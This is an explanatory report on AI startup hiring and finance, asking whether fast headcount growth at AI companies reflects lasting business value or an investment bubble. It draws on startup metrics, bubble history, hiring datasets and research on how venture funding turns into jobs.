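# AI startup hiring: lasting business value or an investment bubble?

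## How startups pay for staff before they earn, and what would count as a bubble

An AI startup is a young, usually private company whose main product depends on artificial intelligence. Some, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are model developers, which train their own large AI models. Most of the rest are application companies, which buy access to those models and use them in the products they sell, such as coding assistants or software that answers customer-service calls. Both kinds tend to hire before sales can cover the wages, and investors make up the difference. A startup's headcount, the number of people it employs on a given date, can therefore double on money from customers, investors or both. The growth looks the same from outside, but the source of the money starts to matter when investors lose interest.

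### Rounds, burn and runway

Most of the investors' money is venture capital, which goes into young private companies in return for shares. It arrives in rounds, starting with a seed round and followed by Series A, Series B and so on. At each round, the company and its new investors agree a price per share, which sets the company's valuation. The company doesn't have to repay the money. The founders spend it and hope to raise the next round at a higher share price before the money runs out.

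Net burn is the cash a company spends each month minus the cash it receives from customers. Runway is the number of months its cash will last, or cash in hand divided by net burn. *Burn rate* (Hoyle, 2025), a guide for founders from the software company Carta, gives the simple example of a company that raises £2 million and burns £100,000 a month, so has a runway of 20 months.

Here is an invented application company before and after it doubles its staff from 50 to 100. Compute means the chips, servers and cloud services that run its AI models.

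| Invented firm, per month | 50 staff | 100 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll, at $20,000 each | $1.0m | $2.0m |
| Compute | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Other costs | $0.3m | $0.3m |
| Cash from customers | $0.6m | $0.6m |
| **Net burn** | **$1.2m** | **$2.2m** |
| Cash in hand | $24m | $24m |
| **Runway** | **20 months** | **about 11 months** |

By hiring 50 more people, the founders have shortened the time until the company runs out of money by nine months. That may be the right decision if the new staff bring in sales quickly enough. But *Hiring Too Fast / Too Slow*, a Continuations blog post on startup management, points out that payroll is the largest fixed expense at most internet startups and that firing is much harder than hiring.

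### Four ways to describe the same sales and losses

The invented firm had sales of $0.6m last month, which gives it a revenue run rate of $7.2m (one month's sales multiplied by 12). If its sales began the year at $50,000 a month and rose by $50,000 every month, its accounts would show $3.9m in revenue for the year. Both numbers are correct, but the run rate is a projection, and the faster a company grows, the further its run rate exceeds the revenue it has booked.

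Model developers often announce run rates, which project a year's revenue from recent sales. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, over $30 billion by early April 2026 and over $47 billion in May, according to figures collected by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Willison also cites a Reuters Breakingviews report, based on an unnamed person familiar with the formula, that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. Most of the run rate may therefore come from usage-based revenue, which customers can usually reduce without breaking a contract. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calculates that a later run rate of $65 billion equals about $5.4 billion in one month.

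Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for AI companies includes compute. It depends heavily on which costs a company counts as direct. Suppose the invented firm spends $0.3m of its compute bill on answering customers' requests and the rest on testing new products. Its gross margin is 50% if it counts only the $0.3m, and 17% if it counts the whole bill.

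Operating loss is the shortfall of revenue against the costs of running the business. Net loss also counts financing and changes in valuation, so it can include very large charges that use no cash. For example, accounting rules can require a company to record a loss because rights it sold to investors have become more valuable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October. That is about five times its revenue, but the net loss alone doesn't show how much cash the company spent, which requires looking at the operating loss and the cash flow. How long a company can keep paying salaries depends on its net burn.

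### Durable value, bubbles and the difficulty of telling

A company has durable business value if customers paying from their own earnings cover all its costs, including payroll, and continue to do so after investors stop adding money. One can check this with the company's accounts and a list of its customers.

A bubble is a period in which prices and investment rise well beyond what later earnings support, and then fall sharply. The fall is quick to observe, but it takes longer to learn whether earnings support the prices. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by the business historians Goldfarb and Kirsch, opens with the online toy shop eToys. In February 2000 investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us. eToys had sold $30 million of toys in 1999, as much as Toys "R" Us sold in a day, and Toys "R" Us had also made a profit of $376 million. To justify its price, eToys would have had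 to become a better business than the largest toy retailer in the country. It shut in March 2001, with its shares at nine cents.

Many economists would not call every rise and fall a bubble. They define a bubble as a departure from fundamental value, meaning the profits a reasonable person would expect at the time, and some deny that such departures occur at all. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore call any sharp rise and fall a "boom and bust episode" and reserve "bubble" for those in which investors were fooled. A reasonable bet that fails looks the same afterwards as a foolish one. The distinction matters for policy, since a government might want to protect investors who were fooled but not those who knowingly gambled. It makes little difference to employees, so the definition above leaves out investors' state of mind.

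Another way to define a bubble is by price alone. *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026) uses the investment firm GMO's rule, under which an asset is in a bubble when its price is two standard deviations (a measure of normal variation) above its long-term trend after inflation. Anyone with the data can apply this rule, and GMO found more than 300 cases, though a few, such as oil after 1970, proved to be lasting shifts. The rule works poorly for startups because a three-year-old private company has no long-term trend, and its price moves only when it raises a funding round.

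Goldfarb and Kirsch went through 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, including those that set off no speculation, and looked for what the bubbles had in common. They settled on four conditions:

- **Uncertainty** about how anyone will make money from the invention, and who.
- **Pure plays**, companies whose fortunes hang on that one technology and whose shares people can buy.
- **A story** that lines up investors' beliefs, often after some public event such as Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic.
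- **Novice investors**, who are unlikely to recognise what nobody can yet know.

These four factors raise the odds of a bubble, but the two say explicitly that none is necessary and that all four together do not guarantee one. Their best example is Charles Brush's electric arc lamps, which amazed crowds in both Cleveland and London around 1880. No one in either city knew whether the money would come from bulbs or from current. In Cleveland, a circle of rich local businessmen held the shares and rarely traded them, and speculation never took hold. London's exchange listed small companies and gave buyers two weeks to pay. British electrical companies registered £9 million of capital in the first five months of 1882, and the shares fell sharply that May.

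AI startups in 2026 sit somewhere between the two cities. Uncertainty and stories are plentiful. Most of the companies are private, as in Cleveland, so the public cannot buy shares in them. But Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, reported that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and became a $1.5 trillion company, so small investors can now buy into a very large company focused on AI. Novices also invest in private markets. Venture capitalists with under five years' experience made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000.

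Attempts to identify a bubble before it bursts have a mixed record. Fortune (2026) noted in August that the AI bubble "was supposed to pop in 2025" and had not. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, economists at Cambridge and London Business School have since used language models to score 170 years of *The Economist* for signs of speculation. They put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at up to 97%, compared with 94% before the dot-com crash. The Intellectualist (2026), in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, pointed out that 97% is the top of a range, and the researchers themselves found that financial journalists warn of bubbles far too often. The index also covers the market as a whole, so it cannot distinguish a company with paying customers from one without.

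### Three tests for a company's jobs

Three questions do separate them, and each has an answer in figures.

1. Does hiring follow revenue, or does it follow funding rounds?
2. Would the revenue survive if the customers' own investors withdrew?
3. Can the company meet its payroll without new capital?

**Hiring and revenue.** Paul Graham (2015), who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, thinks the big staffs of successful startups are "probably more the effect of growth than the cause". He also thinks venture capitalists push founders to overhire, because a fund can risk losing some of its many companies in pursuit of one huge success, while a founder has only one. He has met many startups but offers no count to support this. One way to check it for a given company is to compare the dates of its hires with those of its funding rounds and sales. Dates alone can mislead, because a jump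 in sales makes it easier to raise money, and hiring then follows both. Revenue per employee (annual revenue divided by headcount) helps here. At its current run rate, the invented firm makes $144,000 per employee, which falls to $72,000 on the day it doubles its staff. If the figure is back near $144,000 about a year later, revenue has caught up with the hiring. If it is still $72,000, the funding round is still paying for the new staff.

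**Revenue from venture-funded customers.** Graham (2010), in *What Happened to Yahoo*, describes working there in 1998, when Yahoo's growing revenue encouraged investors to fund other internet startups. Those startups spent the money on Yahoo advertisements, which raised Yahoo's revenue again. He concluded at the time that he should sell. The sales were real, but venture capital funded part of the demand. AI model developers that sell to venture-funded application companies face the same risk, as do application companies that sell to other startups. If half of the invented firm's $0.6m came from such customers and they all cancelled, its net burn would rise to $1.5m and its runway would fall from 20 months to 16.

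A closer loop is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. The economist and venture investor William Janeway (2025), in *Pinpointing The AI Bubble’s Economic Fundamentals*, sees one between chipmakers such as Nvidia, cloud providers such as Oracle, and OpenAI. Having customers who pay from their own profits does not prove durable value, though. Yahoo's other big advertisers, such as Procter & Gamble, had profits of their own, but Graham complained that they paid far more than banner advertisements were worth. Customers like these can also leave once they realize they are overpaying.

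Graham calls a startup "default alive" if its remaining money would cover payroll and other expenses until it reaches profit, without new capital. This assumes that expenses stay constant and revenue keeps growing as it has in recent months. Otherwise, the startup is "default dead". He says half the founders he talks to do not know which description fits their company.

The invented firm, with 50 staff and sales growing by $50,000 a month, breaks even after 24 months and uses about $14m of its $24m by then. It is default alive even though its runway is only 20 months, because the runway calculation assumes no growth. With 100 staff and the same growth, it would need 44 months to break even but would run out of cash in the thirteenth. For the hiring to pay for itself, the new people would have to double the growth in sales to about $100,000 a month from the start. Even that estimate is optimistic,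 because it holds the compute bill constant while customers use more compute. If half of each extra dollar of sales went on compute, the lower gross margin would make even the original firm of 50 run out of cash in its thirtieth month, a year and a half before breaking even, without any new hires.

Failing the payroll test is normal for a young company, and venture capital exists to carry companies through that stage. Graham reckons that a company whose revenue is growing more than fivefold a year can only start to expect investors' interest. A company should cause worry when it fails all three tests, meaning that it hires after funding rounds, sells to other companies that live on funding rounds, and needs another round to pay its staff.

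### Bubbles that leave something behind

An investment bubble can still leave lasting value. The economist Carlota Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, argues that each technological revolution since the 1770s has passed through a bubble about midway. In the first two or three decades, which she calls installation, financiers invest heavily in the new technology and its networks. At the height of the British railway mania in 1847, railways took nearly 55% of the country's fixed investment. A crash follows, and then deployment, a longer and steadier period in which the rest of the economy learns to use what the speculators paid for. In her account, networks need speculators to get built because they cost a great deal up front and are slow to return a profit, and the gains of deployment depend on governments reining in finance after the crash.

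Janeway calls these "productive bubbles". The companies that laid the rails, power grids and fibre-optic cable went bust, he writes, but what they built stayed in place. He would judge a bubble by what people are betting on and whether they finance it with shares or debt, since debt-financed bubbles are the ones that bring down economies. But the benefits came slowly and went mostly to other companies. Work on the first American railroad began in 1828, and Montgomery Ward, which Janeway regards as the first great business that railways made possible, dates from 1872, too late to help workers at railroads that had already failed.

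Perez is among those who doubt that AI fits her pattern as commentators usually apply it, with a crash followed by a golden age of AI. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, classes AI as a late development within the computing revolution that began in the 1970s, as plastics were within mass production. She had already placed that revolution's bubble in 2000 and 2007–08. AI chips also go out of date in a few years, whereas a railway embankment lasts a century. The economist Jared Bernstein, in conversation with Paul Krugman (2026) in *bubbel trubbel*, thinks AI is "probably a bubble" but also likely to raise productivity significantly.

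In *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, Brad DeLong finds Janeway's account good but much too simple. He expects people to gain enormously from being able to question their data in plain language, but he also expects competition to push the price of that ability so low that the companies selling it earn little. In that case, the technology could last and customers could use it every day without ever paying enough to cover the payrolls of the startups that built it.

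## Which AI startups are hiring fast, and which are not

Nobody publishes a full count of the people AI startups employ. The closest substitutes come from companies that hold other firms' records. Carta keeps shareholder lists for startups, Pave sells salary comparisons, and the investment firm ICONIQ collects accounts from companies it has backed. Their figures for staff growth over the past two or three years range from almost none to a tripling. Much of the difference comes from which companies each one covers.

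### Startups as a whole

*Startup Funding Rose 64 Percent While Hiring Fell 10 Percent* (Walker, 2026) uses the broadest data, Carta's records of more than 50,000 US startups. Over three years, these startups raised over $300 billion and hired nearly a million people. Walker, who runs Carta's research team, has data back to 2013 and had never before seen total hiring fall while funding rose steeply. Part of the 64% rise in funding is a recovery from 2023, the first of the three years, when fundraising was weak.

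Most of the million hires replaced people who had left. Walker (2025), in *The missing startup jobs*, subtracts everyone who quit or was laid off and finds a net gain of about 68,000 people over the ten quarters to mid-2025. Across 50,000 companies, that averages a little more than one person each.

In December 2025, more people left Carta's startups than joined them, for the first time since March 2024, according to *How AI is changing the compensation game for VC-backed startups* (Dowd and Neville, 2026). In January 2026 the startups hired 26,030 people and lost 20,378, according to Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* (2026). But January is usually the busiest month for startup hiring, and this was the slowest January since 2018, 65% below the peak of January 2022. Hiring in recent months can also be undercounted, because startups usually log new staff only after the board has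 approved their share grants.

Teams have also become smaller at each funding stage. The average Series D company on Carta had 131 employees in 2025, 29% below the 2023 peak, and the average Series B company went from 53 to 45. The median seed company has four employees, or five according to Walker (2026) in *State of Startup Compensation Highlights From 1M Employees*. Walker still called hiring "sluggish" in May but saw no rise in layoffs. These averages compare different companies at the same stage, so they don't rule out fast hiring. A startup that reaches Series B in two years with 45 people has hired faster than one that got there in four years with 53.

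Revelio Labs (2025), which compiles workforce data, found a similar fall at Series A, from a median of 57 employees in 2020 to 44 in 2024, and then a small rise to 47 in 2025. Its typical Series A company is larger than Carta's average Series B company, so the two firms are clearly counting different things, probably partly because Carta counts only employees who hold shares or options. Walker (2025), in *Is AI Taking Startup Jobs What the Data Actually Shows*, thinks some startups are hiring offshore or part-time staff instead. Companies can also opt out of Carta's research, according to Carta's *Data Desk*. If any of the largest AI companies have done so, Carta's totals are too low where hiring is fastest.

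Carta's totals are limited as evidence about AI jobs mainly because they combine AI startups with all the others. AI companies took roughly 40% of the money that startups on Carta raised in 2025, and 54% in early 2026, so they account for much of the rise in funding, but this doesn't mean they account for the fall in hiring. In his July 2025 post, Walker partly blamed AI tools for the fall, asking why five engineers who can do the work of fifteen would hire a sixth. Dowd and Neville agree that AI has sped up the decline, but think hiring would probably have fallen after the 2021 boom anyway.

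### Companies that more than double their revenue

ICONIQ sorts companies by how fast their revenue is growing, and fast hiring is easy to find in its top group. SaaStr (2026), a site for founders of software companies, published these medians:

| Revenue growth | Headcount growth, 2025 | Headcount growth, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100% | 119% | 133% |
| 50–100% | 46% | 25% |
| 25–50% | 16% | 10% |
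| Under 25% | 4% | 3% |
| **Companies in the sample** | **195** | **57** |

Companies in the top group have doubled their rate of hiring in two years, from headcount growth of only 65% in 2024. Companies with revenue growth of 50–100% are healthy businesses, but they cut their rate of hiring almost in half between 2025 and 2026. If one of them grew its revenue by 75% each year and hired at the median rate for its group, its revenue per employee would have risen by 20% in 2025 and by 40% in 2026.

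The same calculation isn't possible for the top group, because it has no upper limit on revenue growth. A company that grew 110% and increased its staff by 133% would have 10% less revenue per employee, but with 300% growth and the same hiring it would have about 70% more. SaaStr suspects that the fastest growers are becoming less efficient, but concedes that some of them may be growing by 200% or 300%.

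The 2026 figures rest on only 57 companies. If they split evenly between the four groups, each median would describe about 14 companies, and one or two unusual ones could move it a good deal. This is a bigger problem for the middle of the table than for the top. Hiring in the top group had already rebounded to 119% in 2025, when the sample was 195, and rose only 14 points more in 2026. But the drop from 46% to 25% happened entirely between the 2025 and 2026 samples, so it would be sensible to wait for the full-year figures before relying on it much.

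ICONIQ's sample consists of its own portfolio companies and some public software companies, so these are businesses that a successful investor chose or that reached the stock market. The top row also includes only companies that doubled their revenue, which leaves out any startup that doubled its staff and then failed to find customers. We therefore can't use the 133% to work out how many startups hired just as fast without the sales to match.

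SaaStr says the companies now in the top group are "overwhelmingly" AI-native, meaning built around AI from the start. It gives no count, and ICONIQ's table does not separate AI companies from the rest.

### AI startups against their peers

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) does make that separation. Hyunjin Kim of the business school INSEAD and Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School classified startups as AI-native or not and matched them to workforce records. Their sample covered startups that went through Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024, and US venture-backed startups that closed their first funding round in the same years. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller than other startups of the same industry and age group. Engineers made up a 13% larger share of their staff, while the shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15% lower. They had about half a level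 less hierarchy, and investors valued them about as highly as their larger peers.

The finding is that entry-level workers make up a 15% smaller share of staff, though some news coverage described it as 15% less entry-level hiring. The firms are also smaller, so the gap in the number of entry-level jobs is wider. A firm that is 25% smaller and has a 15% lower share of entry-level workers employs about 36% fewer of them. By the same arithmetic, it employs about 15% fewer engineers, even though they make up a larger share of its staff.

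The size of the gap depends heavily on which firms are compared. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the average AI startup in the paper's Y Combinator sample had about 13 workers, while the average non-AI startup had 42. Most of that difference disappears when Kim and Koning compare firms of the same industry and age group, probably because AI startups tend to be younger. The gap is only 12% in the broader sample of venture-backed companies, so the 25% figure applies to graduates of one selective programme.

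Kim and Koning also asked why the AI firms are smaller. The firms' employees might work faster with AI tools, or their products might do work that a conventional company would need people for. Job advertisements at AI-native firms mention specific tools, such as the coding assistant Cursor, 2.6 times as often as those at other firms, but mentioning these tools does not predict a smaller team once the researchers control for other factors. Putting AI into the product does predict a smaller team, by about ten people. At FazeShift, one of their examples, a team of ten handles invoicing and collections for customers.

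An AI startup that spends money on computing in place of some staff can still have a high net burn, even with a small team. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), a survey of about 300 executives at software companies that build AI products, found that as the products grow, staff account for a smaller share of costs and the computing used to answer customers accounts for a larger share.

Kim and Koning stress that their results are correlations, and their sample stops with companies from 2024, before much of the latest surge in funding. Most importantly, they measure the size of firms rather than their growth, and a company with 13 employees can double its staff by hiring 13 people. An earlier comparison, *Is AI taking out engineering jobs?* (Shad, 2025), comes closer to measuring hiring speed. Among software companies on Carta that raised a Series A round in 2024, the median AI company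 had hired nine people since the round and the median non-AI company had hired twelve. The typical AI startup was therefore hiring no faster than other startups. A few companies at the top may still have been hiring hundreds, which a median would not show.

### Robotics, data centres and defence

Pave reports its steepest growth outside software. Pave's *Forget the AI labs* (2026), published in October, compares headcount with mid-2024.

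| Sector | Headcount growth since mid-2024 |
|---|---|
| Data centres and clean energy | 218% |
| Robotics and physical AI | 210% |
| Aerospace and defence | 158% |
| Rest of technology | 68% |

Pave attributes hiring in robotics to the need for more engineers, factory workers and field staff for each new product, whereas a software company can sell more without adding many people. Carta's figures show a similar pattern. Hardware startups on Carta made 1.7 hires for every departure in 2025, more than any other common sector, compared with 1.4 for subscription software companies, while gaming startups lost staff.

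The 68% figure is harder to believe. Carta's startups barely grew over most of the same period, and SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts hiring at twelve of the largest technology companies 25% below its 2019 level. Pave has data on more than two million employees at over 9,000 companies, but its clients are likely to be growing faster than most, because companies probably start paying for salary comparisons when they are about to hire. If Pave has also gained clients since mid-2024 and not adjusted for them, its growth rates are too high. The gap between sectors is probably more reliable than any single rate, with robotics growing about three times as fast as ordinary technology companies.

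Many of these employers are not AI startups in the sense used here. Data-centre and energy companies are hiring project managers, warehouse staff and production supervisors to build and run the sites that AI models need. Their orders come largely from technology companies investing in AI, so a fall in that investment would threaten these jobs too. Defence companies hire when they win contracts, and venture capital has also helped them hire. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz has put more than $1 billion into a fund for companies that make products such as drones and missiles.

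### Engineers, researchers and sales staff

SignalFire, itself a venture investor, tracks hiring at young startups backed by the 100 top venture firms. In June 2026 their hiring was only 4% below its 2019 level, much better than in Carta's data. SignalFire and Carta count differently, but part of the gap is probably real, since startups with well-known backers can usually raise more money. Compared with 2019, these startups hired 7% more engineers, but 22% fewer designers and 18% fewer marketing staff. Their entry-level hiring fell by about 76%.

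The mix of engineering jobs has also changed. Since late 2022, the share that go to AI and machine-learning engineers has grown by 39%, and the share for research engineers by 28%. The share for forward-deployed engineers, whom a company places with its customers to get the product working, has grown by 30%. The share for front-end engineers, who build the parts of software that users see, has fallen by about 25%. These are relative changes in share, so a role that was rare in 2022 may still be rare even if its share has grown by 30%.

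ICONIQ's survey shows the same pattern at companies that sell AI products. Research and development, sales, and product and design teams are growing, while customer support and administration have shrunk. Half the companies plan to add forward-deployed engineers, yet a third of them also expect smaller teams overall, which is surprising for companies that should be part of a hiring boom. These are plans, and executives can change them quickly if sales differ from what they expected.

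The largest AI model developers advertise more sales jobs than research jobs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the companies' careers pages in March for the research group Epoch AI. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Jobs helping customers adopt AI rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Listings are a rough guide to hiring, because one listing can lead to ten hires or none. The share of research jobs can also fall while their number grows, if total listings grow faster.

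Denain and Hutcheson conclude that customers are struggling to make full use of the products. Hiring deployment engineers is evidence of demand, since a company has little reason to hire one unless customers have signed up or seem about to. A researcher's job is further from any sale and may depend on investors' money for years. But customers who need an engineer's help cost more to serve than customers who can just log in, and they may not keep paying after the engineer leaves. Gross margin may not show that extra cost, because most companies in ICONIQ's survey treat forward-deployed engineers as a revenue role, which would normally put their wages under sales.

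### How few companies do the fast hiring

None of these datasets gives the share of AI startups that have doubled their staff, but a rough check using Carta's totals suggests that they are a minority. Carta's startups gained about 27,000 people a year between them. If one in ten had grown from 10 employees to 20 in a year, those 5,000 companies would have added 50,000 people, and the other 45,000 would have had to lose 23,000. So either fewer than one in ten were growing that fast, or many of the others were shrinking.

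One company can visibly change totals of this size. Anthropic went from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to roughly 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to GTMnow's *How Startup Equity Works* (2026). It grew by about 200 people a month, nearly a tenth of what all 50,000 startups on Carta had been adding together.

Investors are concentrating their money in a similar way. Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*, reported in July that seed and Series A valuations were the highest ever, while startups were completing fewer rounds. In earlier booms, the number of rounds rose along with valuations. The 95th-percentile seed valuation rose from $72 million to $200 million in a year. This money often goes to the companies whose revenue is growing fastest.

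## How a funding round turns into hires

Founders usually decide how many people to hire before they have the money to pay them. Investors want to know how a company will spend their money, so a pitch includes a budget for the next year and a half or so. Much of that budget is for new hires, such as six engineers by spring and four salespeople by summer. Once the round closes, the founders start hiring.

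### From the pitch to the payroll

The invented firm has 50 staff, $24m in hand and a net burn of $1.2m a month. If it raises another $36m and wants the combined $60m to last 24 months, it can burn $2.5m a month, $1.3m more than before. At $20,000 a month each, the extra would pay for 65 more people, bringing the staff to 115, if they all started on the first day and sales stayed flat.

Investors can influence this plan through the board and the size of the round. The lead investor often takes a seat on the board, which approves the yearly budget, including the headcount and a sales target. In Stanford GSB's *VC Funding Signals Growth Strategy* (2002), the accounting professor Antonio Davila explained that in later rounds, venture capitalists put in less cash when they fear that a company will grow too aggressively, and more when they want it to grow faster than it could afford alone. In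 early rounds, he said, founders need money "to think and try things", and they typically spend it on hiring and on raising existing employees' pay to the market average.

The invented firm's $60m lasts 24 months, and the next round could take six months to arrange, so the founders have to start pitching by about month 18, based on the sales growth they can show by then. If it takes three months to recruit a salesperson and another six before that person sells much, a search that starts after month nine is too late to add much to that growth. The firm therefore has to do most of its hiring in the first nine months or so, well before it knows whether sales will grow enough to pay for it.

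If sales have grown, the firm can raise a bigger round at a higher share price and hire again. If they haven't, it reaches month 18 with 115 staff and $15m, enough for six more months, and has to raise money on weak sales. It could have hired more gradually, but then it would probably have had less growth to show.

Competition for staff also pushes founders to hire early. Few people have trained a large AI model, and a rival that has just raised money may offer them a job immediately. If a founder waits until sales can cover an engineer's salary, the engineer may have gone elsewhere or may want higher pay. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, co-founded the AI company Discovery Loop in August 2026. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that the founders held more than 400 interviews, mostly in a café, before they had an office.

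Cheap capital has a similar effect. Ten engineers at $20,000 a month cost $4.8m over two years. If investors value the company at $50m, counting the new money, the founders give up 9.6% of it to pay for those engineers, compared with 2.4% at a valuation of $200m. At the higher valuation, the founders lose much less if the hires turn out to be a mistake. The firm's rivals also use cheap money to bid for the same engineers, so the two pressures tend to come at the same time.

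Saerom Lee, who teaches management at the Wharton business school, founded a technology startup as a student and followed his investors' advice to outpace competitors. He told the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that the company failed as a result, because it was "spending cash to scale our business without thinking carefully" about strategy.

### Whether the money causes the growth

Companies that raise venture capital tend to grow faster than companies that don't, but investors also look for companies that are about to grow. Suppose investors fund a firm that goes from 50 staff to 100 in a year, while a similar firm they turned down goes from 50 to 55. The funded firm added 45 more jobs than the other. But if investors chose it because it had just signed a large customer, and it would have reached 80 staff with that customer anyway, the money created only 20 of those jobs. The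 firm would have added the other 25 without the funding.

Economists call the 20 jobs the treatment effect and the 25 the selection effect. Nobody can observe what the firm would have done without the round, so researchers have to estimate it.

Founders also choose their type of funding. Ando (2025), in *Dynamics of High‐Growth Young Firms and the Role of Venture Capitalists*, models startups that choose between venture capital, wealthy individuals and banks depending on their growth potential. If the founders who expect the most growth seek venture capital, investors could pick among them at random and still end up with fast-growing companies. The model, fitted to US Census data, also attributes around 22% of venture-backed firms' growth to the investors' management advice.

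The dates of hires help less than one might expect in showing how funding leads to hiring. *Venture capital financing and the growth of startup firms* (Davila, Foster and Gupta, 2003) used payroll records from 606 organisations to compare staff numbers and average salaries around each funding round. The records run from January 1994 to May 2000, a period that includes the dot-com boom. In early rounds, raising money at all mattered more for a company's growth than the amount raised. In later rounds the amount mattered a good deal, and headcount grew both before and after the round.

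Companies may hire before a funding round for two reasons. They may already have been growing, which attracted the investors, or their founders may have been confident of the money and started spending early, in which case the round caused the hiring that preceded it. Davila leaned towards the second explanation because he thought later-stage companies had the resources to grow as soon as a round looked credible. He and his colleagues also found that employees became less likely to quit before an early round closed, apparently because they had heard it was coming. Payroll dates alone can't show which explanation is right for a given company.

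Bertoni, Colombo and Grilli (2011), in *Venture capital financing and the growth of high-tech start-ups*, tried to separate the two effects by following 538 young Italian technology firms, some with venture capital and some without, from 1994 to 2003. They started from Gibrat's law, a rule of thumb that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size, and added whether and when each firm had raised venture capital. To allow for the possibility that investors were responding to the same things that made a firm grow, they used the generalised method of moments. This method typically uses a firm's earlier figures to predict its later ones, so that the effect of this year's funding is not confused with the effect of this year's good news.

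In a study of Italian startups, venture funding had a large effect on growth, especially in employment, and most of it came immediately after the first round. There was little sign that investors had simply picked companies that would have grown anyway. This is good evidence that a first round causes hiring, but investors elsewhere may be more selective. Italy's venture industry was small at the time, and American investors, with thousands of companies to choose from, are probably better placed to pick the ones that would have grown without them.

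*Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* (Bai, 2025) matches 38,491 venture-backed startups in the United States to 779,298 jobs that began between 2003 and 2018. Bai studies how employment changes across a whole local market, such as energy startups in Austin, Texas, when venture funding rises for reasons unrelated to local demand. Suppose one venture firm has long made a large share of the energy investments in Austin. If it starts investing more in the rest of the country, it will probably invest more in Austin too, whether or not Austin's energy startups have improved. Bai uses such shifts to predict each market's funding.

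Doubling the venture money in a local market raised startup employment there by 39%. Departures from startups also rose, by 44%. The estimates include jobs at companies that would not have existed without the extra money, so they don't show how many people a particular company hires after a round. They cover only graduates in professional jobs with online profiles, and the data end before the current AI boom.

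### Rounds that did not lead to hires

*Is AI a Bubble or Hypergrowth market?* (2026), by the British data company Beauhurst, found a much weaker link between funding and hiring. It looked at 641 funding rounds that companies had raised to create jobs. Companies reported a higher headcount in their later accounts after only 286 of those rounds. Beauhurst gives this as 42%, although its counts work out at 45%.

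This could be because founders promised jobs that they had no real plan to create, hired people but lost as many others, or spent the money on raising salaries, as Davila described. Some may have used it to keep paying their existing staff. Some hiring may also be missing from the accounts. UK companies report their average number of employees over the year, and small private companies have nine months after the year ends to file, so hires that follow a recent round can take well over a year to show up. Beauhurst does not give the years of the rounds or say whether all of them were at AI companies, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

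These results are consistent with the studies that find a large effect on jobs. Bai measures total employment, which a few companies can raise by hiring hundreds of people even if most hire nobody. If four of ten funded firms each add 50 people and the other six stay the same size, the average gain is 20 people per firm.

Beauhurst also has no comparison group. It counts a round as producing no jobs if the money let a company keep 20 people it would have laid off, and as a success if the company hired 20 people it would have hired anyway. The 45% therefore measures how often hiring follows a round, not how often a round causes it. Beauhurst treats the gap as a warning sign, since strong funding with weak hiring can mean that companies are starting to conserve cash. It might also mean that AI companies now need fewer people, which Carta's analysts believe is partly true of American startups.

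### What happens to companies that hire early

When a round does lead to hires, the company still has to find enough customers to keep them. *On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms* (Puri and Zarutskie, 2012) compares venture-backed firms with similar firms that had no venture capital, using 25 years of data. The venture-backed firms grew larger, whether they eventually succeeded or failed, but they were no more profitable than the others at exit, such as a sale or a stock market listing.

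Venture-backed firms were also less likely to fail, mostly because fewer of them failed in the first years after raising the money. Investors' cash may explain this, since it can cover a young firm's losses whether or not customers like its product. A job at such a firm may be safer for the first few years than the same job at a firm without investors. But even the venture-backed firms that fail grow larger than comparable firms, so more people lose their jobs when one closes.

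The timing of the hiring seems to matter as well. In *When do startups scale?* (2024), Lee and J. Daniel Kim studied 6.3 million job advertisements from more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010. A startup scales when it puts most of its effort into expanding a business it has settled on. Companies don't announce when this begins, so Lee and Kim took the first advertisement for a manager or a salesperson as the start. The average startup reached that point after about four years.

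Startups that began scaling within six to twelve months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in every 100 other startups fail, 12 to 14 in every 100 early scalers do. Lee and Kim found no sign that more successful acquisitions or stock market listings made up for this. Their explanation is that scaling early gives competitors less time to copy a company, but commits it to a product and a way of selling before it has tested them properly. Early scalers were far less likely to run A/B tests, which compare how customers respond to different versions of a product.

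Lee told Knowledge at Wharton that this happens when founders see some early demand, use it to raise money, and spend the money on salespeople, only to find that the first customers were not typical. His counterexample is the online pharmacy PillPack, which started in 2013, experimented for several years and began hiring heavily in 2016. It reached $100 million in revenue, and Amazon bought it in 2018.

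It is less clear that the early hiring causes the failures. Founders in a crowded market might have to hire quickly and also be more likely to fail, whatever they do. Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring, since a founder who recruits a first salesperson through friends appears to scale later than they did. Lee and Kim also count from the founding date and not from the first sales, which is a problem for AI companies. Some AI application companies have found large numbers of paying customers within a year, and they would count as early scalers even if they hired only to keep up with orders. Lee accepts that scaling early can make sense when a company has to take the whole market to survive, though he doubts that many businesses are in that position.

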